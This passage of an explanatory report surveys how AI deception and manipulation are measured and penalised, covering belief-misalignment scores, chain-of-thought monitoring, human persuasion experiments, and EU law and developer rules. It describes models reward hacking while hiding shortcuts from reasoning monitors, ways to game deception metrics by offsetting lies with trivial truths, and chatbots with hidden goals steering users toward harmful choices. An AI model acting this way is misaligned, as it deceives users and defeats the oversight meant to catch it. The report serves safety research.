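The paper compares individual models by belief misalignment, and on that measure the effect of further training is mixed. The 26% instead matches the average deception count across the four tasks, so these figures alone don't show that RLHF makes models much more deceptive. The table shows two Llama models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that includes RLHF or similar methods.

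| Task | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Llama 70B, before | Llama 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House showing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Only the house seller became more misleading, and its score more than tripled in the larger model. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models without this training may lack the strategic skill to deceive well. A low score can therefore reflect a lack of skill, and a more capable model might score higher.

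### A lie that costs nothing

Suppose a customer is considering a pair of headphones and thinks each of four statements is 50% likely to be true: the headphones are wireless, they fold flat, they come with a case, and they are waterproof. Only the last is false. A chatbot says that the headphones are wireless and waterproof, and the customer fully believes both claims.

| Statement | True? | Error before | Error after |
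|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Waterproof | No | 0.5 | 1 |
| Folds flat | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Comes with a case | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 2 | 2 |

The total error has not changed, so the score is zero, the same as if the chatbot had said nothing. If the chatbot also mentions the case, the total falls to 1.5 and the score becomes negative. Under the formula, the conversation then scores better than silence, even though it has badly misled a customer who wanted the headphones for swimming.

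A system trained against this score could learn to offset each useful lie with a truth that nobody cares about. Longer conversations may also help it, because the formula divides by the number of turns. Before normalisation, the same lie counts for a tenth as much in a ten-turn conversation as in a single reply.

A developer could prevent the cancelling by counting only the facts on which the listener ends up further from the truth:

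Σ max{0, |φᵢ − bᵢ after| − |φᵢ − bᵢ before|}

The headphone conversation would then score 0.5, however many truths the chatbot added. The definition of harm in an earlier section does the same with cases in which someone ends up better off. But under this version a chatbot gets no credit for informing anyone, and it can always get a perfect score by saying nothing. The developer would also have to weight the facts, since a false belief about waterproofing matters more to a swimmer than one about the case.

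Neither formula refers to what the speaker believes, so an honest mistake counts as much as a lie. This makes little difference in the house task, because a seller that describes the house wrongly is contradicting its own instructions. But a chatbot that learned the battery life from an exaggerated brochure would get the same penalty as one that knew the true figure. Many developers would accept that, since they also want to discourage errors, but they couldn't cite the score as a measure of how often their model tries to deceive.

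### What the penalty achieved

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B as the house seller, using about 9,700 pairs of dialogues for training and 2,400 for testing. They applied reinforcement learning to whole conversations, so that a misleading impression built up over several turns would count. KTO and PPO, in the table below, are algorithms for training a model on scores.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
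|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B after instruction tuning | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, prompted to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Llama 8B, imitating filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarded for low misalignment only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| PPO, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

In the main result, PPO lowered the score from the instruction-tuned model's 0.49 to 0.11, a reduction of 77.6%. Prompting was far less effective, and the large Llama model scored worse when prompted to be truthful than it did by default.

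Abdulhai and colleagues write that PPO achieved this without a significant sacrifice in task performance. But task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, though scores varied widely between dialogues. The penalty may not explain the whole drop, since with KTO the seller rewarded only for the task did no better than the one rewarded only for low misalignment (0.40 against 0.39). Training the model to imitate filtered dialogues roughly halved misalignment with almost no loss of reward, which may suit a developer who needs to maintain sales.

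The 0.11 shows that training can lower the score, but it is weaker evidence that training reduces deception, because the researchers trained on the same score that they report. The score's correlation of 0.788 with human ratings comes from dialogues across all four tasks, and it may not hold for a seller trained to get a low score. If that seller had learned to offset lies with harmless truths, its score would be just as low.

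### Filters and susceptible users

Training on users' ratings often provides no list of true facts to compare beliefs with. Williams and colleagues therefore tried instead to limit the harm from simulated user feedback by continuing the model's ordinary safety training and by using language models as judges to filter out problematic conversations. Each method helped in some settings and backfired in others.

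A filter can backfire. Once one removed the booking assistant's lies, the assistant began talking users out of their trips. Users still gave bad ratings when they learned that a booking had failed, so training still rewarded anything that kept them from finding out. The filter blocked only lying, not the other ways of raising ratings by influencing what users believed.

The therapy chatbot, which gave harmful encouragement only to the 2% of users who would reward it, also shows how hard such behaviour is to detect in testing. An average over all users hides it almost completely. If the chatbot raised each susceptible user's total error by 0.5 and misled nobody else, the average would rise by only 0.01. A random sample of 100 users has about a 13% chance of including no susceptible users, and that assumes the test users resemble the real ones. A test that lacked the cues that trigger the behaviour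 would miss it, however many users the test included.

A penalty on each conversation can in principle cover such cases, because it applies to every harmful exchange, however rare. It works only if the judge recognises the harm, and encouragement that would be kind to one user may be dangerous to another.

### The accident at Google

The penalties discussed so far apply to what a system tells someone. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this *chain of thought* for signs of misbehaviour. One kind of misbehaviour is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task.

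*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, but the shortcuts did not become less frequent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

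If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, shortcuts the model didn't admit became about four times as common, while those it admitted fell by about 10%. Someone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have concluded that the penalty was slightly effective.

In a comparable Google run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, but the run was small and Google did not use it for any production model.

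An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, reports the same effect from deliberate experiments and adds that it depends on the amount of optimisation. When researchers made a reasoning monitor's output part of the reward, a little optimisation made the agents both more capable and better behaved. With too much optimisation, the agents kept hacking at a significant rate but hid their intent in their written reasoning. A developer who stopped early could reasonably think that the method had succeeded.

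A model can learn to hide a shortcut without planning to, because training strengthens whatever scores well, and a shortcut scores better when the model does not mention it.

### When a larger penalty makes things worse

An example with invented numbers shows when a penalty encourages disguise. Suppose a sales chatbot can behave in four ways, and training penalises any conversation that a detector flags. The expected reward for each behaviour is its gain minus the penalty times the chance of being flagged.

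| Behaviour | Gain | Chance of being flagged | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 2 | Score, penalty of 8 | Score, penalty of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open manipulation | 1 | 90% | 1 | −0.8 | −6.2 | −9.8 |
| Disguised manipulation | 0.8 | 10% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Honest persuasion | 0.5 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Silence | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the chatbot gets the most reward from open manipulation. A penalty of 2 makes open manipulation no longer worthwhile, but the chatbot does best with disguised manipulation, and the share of conversations that the detector flags drops from 90% to 10%. Honest persuasion gets the highest reward only if the penalty is between 6 and 10. Above 10, the penalties from false alarms outweigh the reward for honest persuasion, and the chatbot does best to say nothing.

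The range depends on the detector. If it flagged disguised manipulation only 5% of the time, the same rate as for honest persuasion, both would lose the same amount, and disguised manipulation would keep its lead of 0.3 however large the penalty. So a penalty can favour honest persuasion only if the detector can still tell it apart from the best-disguised manipulation that training finds.

Before training, disguised manipulation may be so rare that a detector can miss most of it and still classify nearly every conversation correctly. Training a model against that detector can then make the missed cases common.

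### How far the comparison with written reasoning goes

A model loses little by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning, because it can still take the shortcut. But to sell the headphones to a swimmer by deception, the chatbot has to make the swimmer believe something false. A penalty for causing that belief therefore applies to the deception itself, and the chatbot cannot avoid it by wording the same lie more innocently.

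Deception can avoid the penalty if the measurement is wrong. Abdulhai and colleagues measure belief by asking a language model what the listener would think. A vague reassurance that convinces a person but leaves that model undecided would go unpenalised, as would a lie about a fact that the developer left off the list. The belief score is a better target than a count of suspicious phrases, but it is still an estimate that a model can learn to exploit in training.

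Manipulation without false beliefs is more like the Google case. A judge might penalise phrases such as "last chance" or "after all I've done for you", but a model could drop them and still create urgency or guilt. For example, it could create urgency by mentioning at the right moment, perhaps truthfully, that other customers are looking at the same item.

Reasoning and output aren't fully separate either. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes tasks whose target answers the researchers had altered, so that a model could succeed only by tampering with the program that checked its work or by reading the answer from it. The researchers penalised the model for mentioning this in its final output. According to the paper, such a penalty can also make the reasoning less revealing, even when the reasoning itself isn't penalised.

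A penalty with no connection to honesty can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a model trained with a KL penalty, a common way to keep a model's outputs close to those of its earlier version. The model learned to hack while its reasoning described an attempt to solve the problem properly. Penalising deceptive messages may therefore also make a model's reasoning less useful as evidence of what it is doing.

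### Keeping the evidence usable

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. The company instead uses what the monitors find to fix flaws in its training environments, which removes opportunities for shortcuts rather than penalising models for mentioning them. Mowshowitz thinks this use has not yet put enough pressure on models to damage monitoring much. He also notes that written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor for other reasons, and that indirect pressure may be one of them. Three months earlier, Google DeepMind mentioned in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that it had developed a framework for analysing when developers can safely train on written reasoning.

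A developer who shows such restraint gives up some improvement in behaviour now so that the model's reasoning stays informative later. OpenAI's researchers call this loss a *monitorability tax*.

Another approach is to train the model to admit what it is doing before there is any pressure to hide it. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave models questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. They first trained a model to acknowledge when a hint had influenced it, then trained it further by rewarding the wrong answers that other kinds of hint pointed to.

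After the reward training, only 6% of the model's responses were hacks that it did not admit. The figure was 88% without the first stage, and 99% with an alternative method meant to make the model resist the hints. The model acknowledged the hints' influence 8% of the time before the first stage, 42% after it, and 94% after the reward training. It still exploited the hints, but this had become much easier to detect.

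The method works because the second stage rewards the wrong answer whether or not the model admits to following the hint. If the developer then penalised each admission, the model would again earn more reward by staying silent, as happened in the run at Google. The method would also be awkward to use on a sales chatbot, because a model that notes in its reasoning that it is about to mislead a customer will still do so unless something blocks the message. A monitor can block such messages while the chatbot is in use, without feeding its verdicts back into training. The developer still has to find out whether the messages that get through mislead people, and asking those people is much better than relying on a model's estimate of their beliefs.

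## How is manipulation measured in conversations with people?

Asking people what they believe before and after a conversation shows how much their beliefs changed, but not whether the system used fair means or left them worse off. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore assess process harm, the harm of trying to bypass someone's reasoning, separately from outcome harm, the harm from what the person then believes or does.

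Process harm and harmful outcomes can each occur without the other. A chatbot may try to frighten a user but have no effect, which is process harm alone. Or it may give someone sound reasons to eat better, and the person then develops an eating disorder. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that rational persuasion never causes process harm but can still lead to a harmful outcome.

They recommend concentrating on process, partly because it is easier to judge than outcomes. Advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is underweight, and many things besides the conversation affect what a person does next. They also expect process harm to lead to outcome harm, since exploiting someone's biases makes a poor choice more likely. If that were reliably true, a developer could use the number of manipulative techniques in transcripts as an easily obtained warning of harm to users.

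### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

In a Gemini 3 Pro audit that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues measured both sides. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

Each of the 10,101 participants first gave a position on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy or how they would split $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

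- Explicit steering: Gemini had a hidden goal, such as winning the person over to the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.
- Non-explicit steering: Gemini had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive the person or invent information.
- Control: there was no chatbot. The person turned over cards whose arguments favoured one side.

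After at least five exchanges, or after reading the cards, participants gave their position again and made two decisions. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give up part of a small bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a bonus on their chosen strategy. In the health experiments, they could consult an adviser about a food supplement and trade their bonus for a trial of it. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

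A belief counted as *flipped* if the person started on the opposite side from the goal and crossed the midpoint. It counted as *strengthened* if they started neutral or on the goal's side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. In the finance experiments, 153 people in the control group flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. With explicit steering, 327 flipped and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the control group.

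| Result | Policy, explicit | Policy, non-explicit | Finance, explicit | Finance, non-explicit | Health, explicit | Health, non-explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46* | 1.39* | 4.76* | 3.53* | 1.04 | 0.73* |
| Belief flipped | 2.10* | 1.83* | 3.44* | 3.05* | 1.42* | 0.79 |
| Signed petition or sought advice | 1.34* | 1.25* | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.38* | 1.16 | 1.02 |

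Gemini had by far the largest effect on beliefs about investments. On health, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards. The health cards may have been better because they took the form of reviews by other users. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable.

Location also mattered, with results in India differing significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy experiments, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to sign up or pay. A developer who tested only British users on health questions would have learned little about how Americans respond on finance, and even less about how Indians respond on policy.

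### Fewer cues, almost the same influence

To measure process harm, the researchers counted eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging an outside group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Another language model read Gemini's replies and marked each cue. The researchers had checked this model's marking only on policy conversations, so they counted cues only in those.

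The share of replies containing at least one cue was 30.3% with explicit steering and 8.8% without it, a fall of about 71%. The share of opponents who changed sides fell much less, from about 49% to 46%, compared with 31% in the control group. The two versions of the chatbot did not differ significantly on any of the four policy results. Across all three subjects, nine of the twelve comparisons between the versions showed no significant difference.

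The extra cues may still have had an effect, because each group had only about 500 opponents, too few to reliably detect a difference of three percentage points. But any effect in the policy experiments was small compared with the difference between talking to either chatbot and reading the cards.

The results also varied by cue. People changed their beliefs more often in conversations where Gemini cast doubt on their surroundings or disparaged an outside group, and less often where it appealed to fear or guilt. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. These are correlations, so they don't show that appealing to fear made people less likely to change their beliefs. Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

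The link is probably weak partly because the chatbot had other ways to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Hackenburg and others in which the amount of factual information in a model's replies did the most to change people's political views. A model told not to deceive anyone can still supply many facts chosen to favour one side.

The outcome measure cannot distinguish these routes, because a belief counted as flipped whether the person had heard a good argument or a false promise, and whether the new belief was better or worse than the old one. The researchers therefore call the measure *persuasive* efficacy. By contrast, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, describes the concern as AI's ability to change thought and behaviour "in negative and deceptive ways".

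A constraint that penalises manipulative cues would therefore reduce attempts to bypass people's reasoning, which is worthwhile if such attempts are wrong in themselves. But a developer could not assume that it would also reduce the system's influence on what people believe. A sales chatbot could satisfy the constraint by using very few cues and still sell almost as many unsuitable products as before.

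### When the researchers know which choice is worse

Measuring outcome harm directly requires a choice with a known bad answer. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave each of 233 participants three imagined situations, either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had four options, one that suited the stated needs and three that were harmful in different ways. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but costly subscription fees.

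Participants rated the options, talked to one of three chatbots for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had access to the participant's personality scores. The neutral chatbot's instructions were to serve the user. The second chatbot had a hidden target among the harmful options, and its instructions awarded it 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the best option. The third had the same scheme plus a list of eleven established manipulation tactics.

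| Result | Neutral | Hidden target | Hidden target and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the first two figures in the top row as 35.8% and 62.3%, which would make that effect somewhat smaller but still large.

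The list of tactics had no measurable additional effect. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm. This slightly overstates the result, because the second chatbot also had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The result does show that a developer cannot make a system safe by keeping lists of manipulation tactics out of its prompt.

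The third chatbot's replies also suggest that counting cues can miss tactics that aren't on the list. In both kinds of situation, more than four-fifths of its replies used one of four tactics: associating the target with pleasure, diverting attention from drawbacks, presenting drawbacks as benefits, and charm. None of these is on Google DeepMind's list of eight. Guilt trips and false urgency, which are on the list, made up about 5% of its replies in each kind of situation.

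Few participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive in their open comments. For purchases, 13% of those who had talked to the second chatbot and 29% of those who had talked to the third did so. For emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. Nobody had asked them directly about hidden motives, so more may have been suspicious. Still, most people in every group called their chatbot helpful, so a thumbs-up rating would clearly have been a poor way to detect hidden motives.

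Even here, the outcome measure produces false alarms. It counted a move from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift, although the person might have been no worse off. More than a quarter of purchase decisions also moved to a harmful option after a conversation with the neutral chatbot. The researchers suggest that biases in the underlying model may explain this, but some people may have just changed their minds. The situations were hypothetical, so nobody lost any money.

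### Turning a definition into labels

A judge, human or machine, needs a definition of what counts as manipulation. Google DeepMind's judge worked from a definition of each manipulative cue, but applying several of these definitions requires knowledge that is not in the transcript. For example, an appeal to fear means stirring up *excessive* negative emotion by exaggerating or inventing dangers. One of the study's control cards argued that live facial recognition had led to innocent people being jailed. To decide whether a chatbot that repeats this argument is appealing to fear, the judge would have to know how often such jailings happen.

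The judge agreed with experts' labels on 94.8% of clear examples. The researchers then collected harder cases from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had two people label each one. The judge's accuracy fell to 57.3% on these cases.

Experts then labelled a small sample of the hard cases. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.15, and their agreement with ordinary raters was −0.046. The researchers find it somewhat reassuring that the judge was closer to the experts than ordinary raters were. But 0.15 is very low, which means there is hardly any shared standard for a judge to learn in borderline cases.

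*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that tries to settle some borderline cases by showing the judge the model's stated plans. It defines 15 manipulation strategies, including fabrication, false urgency, emotional blackmail, fostering dependency and "feint and bait". The tested model talks for four turns with a simulated user, under a private instruction that sets its main objective. At each turn it writes a thought, which the user does not see, and then a reply. The judge reads both and scores every strategy from 0 to 10, with additional rules for each type of scenario. A concession to the user may look harmless by itself but score as manipulation if the accompanying thought describes a plan to lower the user's guard.

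Across 1,000 scenarios and 13 models, the four models with average totals above 30 out of 150 were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. These were also among the most capable models tested. GPT-5.4 was comparably capable but scored lower, so capability alone does not determine how much a model manipulates. To check the scores, 14 trained people annotated 1,680 of the dialogues, with two people independently scoring each dialogue.

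Scoring a model's written reasoning brings the definition closer to intent, but it depends on the model writing down its plans. A model that reached the same reply without describing a plan would probably score lower. Developers who trained against these scores would also be penalising written reasoning. In Google's accidental experiment, such penalties taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

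### Do the labels track what happens to people?

In *CogManip*, Yue and colleagues also rated how well the simulated user resisted. Resistance had a correlation of −0.89 with the total manipulation score, so higher scores appear to go with weaker resistance. However, the simulated user and the judge were both versions of GPT-4o, so they may have the same biases about which tactics work on people. Each of the 65 data points was an average for one model in one type of scenario, which removes most of the variation between conversations.

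In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and the UK seek everyday advice from GPT-4o. The study uses a taxonomy called PUPPET, which separates whether an influence is manipulation from whether it is wrong. Whether it is manipulation depends on how hidden it is, what vulnerabilities it exploits and how closely it targets the individual, though it need not have all of these features. Whether it is wrong depends on whose interests it serves and on matters such as how easily the person can reverse the decision.

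The experiment turned these distinctions into six conditions. The chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, a hidden incentive that was for the person's good, or no hidden incentive, and it either used the person's profile or did not. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a statement related to the incentive. For instance, someone who asked whether to start investing rated the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Many of these statements have no agreed truth value, so the study measures how much people's ratings changed, whereas belief misalignment also measures whether people's beliefs moved away from the truth.

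Shen and colleagues then scored every conversation with prompts from four existing methods of detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Most of the scores barely correlated with how far the person's belief had moved. The correlation was −0.022 for a detector of mental manipulation and 0.039 for one designed for courtroom manipulation. The highest correlation, 0.137, came from a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, which does not try to separate manipulation from fair argument.

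Asking a model to predict the change directly worked better. Given the transcript and the person's initial rating, four language models made predictions that correlated with the real changes at between 0.38 and 0.46. These correlations make the models look more accurate than they were. GPT-4o, the best of the four, was wrong by 14.3 points on average. The average change was about 15.8 points in either direction, so always guessing "no change" would have been only slightly less accurate than GPT-4o, and more accurate than Llama 3.1. Adding personality scores and demographic details did not consistently help.

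Labels can help the person in the conversation even if they are poor predictors. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them saw labels during the conversation that named the tactics and hidden incentives in the chatbot's replies. The beliefs of this group moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no labels.

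This experiment comes close to the disclosure test described earlier, which is whether an influence would persist if the person knew how and why the system had chosen it. Most of the influence did not persist, but every participant was talking to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether the same labels on an honest chatbot would have made people reject good advice.

### What a training process can use

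Only the judge's labels are cheap enough to score every conversation in training, but the share of its flags that are wrong depends on how common manipulation is. The published figures for Google DeepMind's judge imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 4.6% of the clear negative examples. Suppose a model uses false urgency in 20 of every 1,000 replies. The judge would catch about 19 of these and wrongly flag about 45 of the other 980. If training penalized every flagged reply, about seven in ten penalties would fall on replies that didn't use false urgency. This estimate assumes that all the cases are clear.

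Simulating the users also distorts the measurement. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the share of Gemini's replies that contained a cue rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with explicit steering, and from 8.8% to 22.3% without it. They think this is probably because simulated people converse differently from real ones. A developer who tunes a penalty on simulated conversations could therefore calibrate it badly for conversations with people.

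Results from real people are hard to use as a training signal, even where a developer can afford them, because they compare groups, while training needs a score for each conversation. With explicit steering, 65% of the finance participants who started on the other side flipped, but so did 35% of those who only read the cards. If the cards alone would have flipped the same share of the people who talked to the chatbot, more than half of those who flipped after talking to it would have done so anyway, and nothing in the data identifies them. Penalising every conversation after which someone changed their mind would penalise the system for those people too, and would penalise the maths tutor for every mistake it corrected. It would also miss manipulation that stops people from changing their minds, such as when a chatbot talks a dissatisfied customer out of cancelling.

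Experiments with people are better suited to checking a model after training. If a model has learned to avoid the listed cues but has found other ways to steer people, its cue count would fall while harmful choices stayed as common as before. To detect this, an experiment needs choices with a known worse option, as in Sabour's study, and a comparison with both a neutral chatbot and a set of cards.

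Such a check can detect only large effects at a reasonable cost. Sabour and colleagues needed only 38 to 40 people in each group, with three decisions each, to detect a rise in harmful purchase choices from 28% to 61%. Reliably detecting a difference as small as the one between Google DeepMind's two policy chatbots would take at least 3,000 people in each group, each time the developer compared two versions of a model.

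## What definitions do current laws and developers' rules use?

The European Union bans manipulative AI only where it has caused significant harm or is reasonably likely to, a much higher threshold than the changes in belief and choice that experiments measure.

### The European prohibition

The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act and has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Four conditions must all hold:

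1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

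The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament added the other two kinds. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets each condition. Several phrases in the article roughly correspond to formal definitions.

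| Wording of the article | Closest formal idea | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| "the objective, or the effect" | Intent | An effect is enough |
| "beyond a person's consciousness" | Covertness | Applies to only one of the three kinds of technique |
| "ability to make an informed decision" | Comparison with a good reasoner | The standard is an average person |
| "would not have otherwise taken" | Comparison with a baseline | A plausible causal link is enough |
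| "significant harm" | Counterfactual harm | There is a threshold, but no formula |

The Commission takes "purposefully" to cover any technique that is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, even without the human intent that the word seems to require. One of its examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, citing the 2023 paper by Carroll, Chan and colleagues. The therapy chatbot trained on users' ratings would probably meet the second condition.

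Manipulation that is "merely incidental", however, does not count as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm. A chatbot that generates false information by mistake may also fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. An authority can therefore ask what the provider could have foreseen and what it did about it, without having to establish what the system was aiming at. This test is closer to recklessness than to the formal definitions of intent.

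The Commission also includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, so an open guilt trip could count.

### Distortion, harm and lawful persuasion

To judge whether a technique distorts behaviour, authorities use consumer law's standard of the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This standard is far less demanding than that of a perfect Bayesian. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even the average consumer's decisions. For the fee on page 38 of a contract, authorities would ask whether a reasonably careful customer is likely to miss it. If a system tailors its manipulation to one individual, they can use that person as the standard instead.

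Authorities need only show that the technique is likely to distort behaviour, or capable of distorting it, not that anyone's behaviour changed. They therefore don't have to establish what each person would have done without the technique, a counterfactual that makes several of the formal definitions hard to compute.

The harm threshold excludes much more. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission lists considerations such as severity, duration, reversibility, the number of people affected and their vulnerability, but gives no figures. Bruises would normally fall below the threshold, while the harm from a chatbot that encourages self-harm would exceed it. One of the Commission's examples of a permitted system is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques, which bypass users' reasoning, to improve their health by helping them stop smoking.

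The Commission also writes that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. This makes it doubtful that the ban covers a system that tricks a million people out of €20 each. One reason Akbulut and colleagues give for measuring smaller harms is that low levels of harm to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as persuasion where the system's objectives are disclosed and people get relevant and accurate information. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Consent can also matter. For example, a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and the learner freely agrees. This protects the maths tutor. Ordinary advertising is also not manipulative in itself.

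Part of the Commission's description of lawful persuasion doesn't work as a test, though. It says that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, but an honest salesperson can want a sale that the customer would be better off without. It also treats compliance with other laws, such as data protection law, as a sign that a practice is lawful persuasion, but a company can comply with data protection law and still frighten people into buying insurance.

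The AI Act's prohibition does not directly constrain training, because the Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. A company may train a manipulative model to study it, but must ensure that any system it releases is not reasonably likely to behave manipulatively.

### What three developers ask of their models

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude is close to the philosophical definitions. It tells Claude not to create false impressions, whether through false statements, technically true ones or selective emphasis. It also forbids Claude to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion if the appeal is accurate and relevant, much as Noggle would allow. The constitution also includes a rough version of the disclosure test: if Claude would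 be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. These rules apply even if nobody is worse off.

OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as guidance for situations that instructions do not explicitly address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two of these directly concern manipulation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

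The Spec also restricts steering users without telling them. In one example, a user who has called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give both sides' arguments and, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, may take a partisan view only if the user explicitly asks for one. The rule depends on whether the slant is concealed, since the same slanted answer is acceptable once the user has requested it.

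Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sees the two documents as different in kind, with OpenAI mostly writing rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue. The difference may be small for a tester, because in both cases the evidence is what the model does.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets levels of capability at which the company plans extra safeguards. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a reasonable consequence. Because the level depends on capability, an honest model could be above it if a criminal could easily repurpose it, and a chatbot that lies to sell headphones could be far below it.

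Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with 10,101 people extend the results Google DeepMind first published under this framework. The researchers define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. "Deliberately" suggests intent, but the researchers didn't measure it.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and note that most measures of this kind are still voluntary.

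### From a paragraph to a training signal

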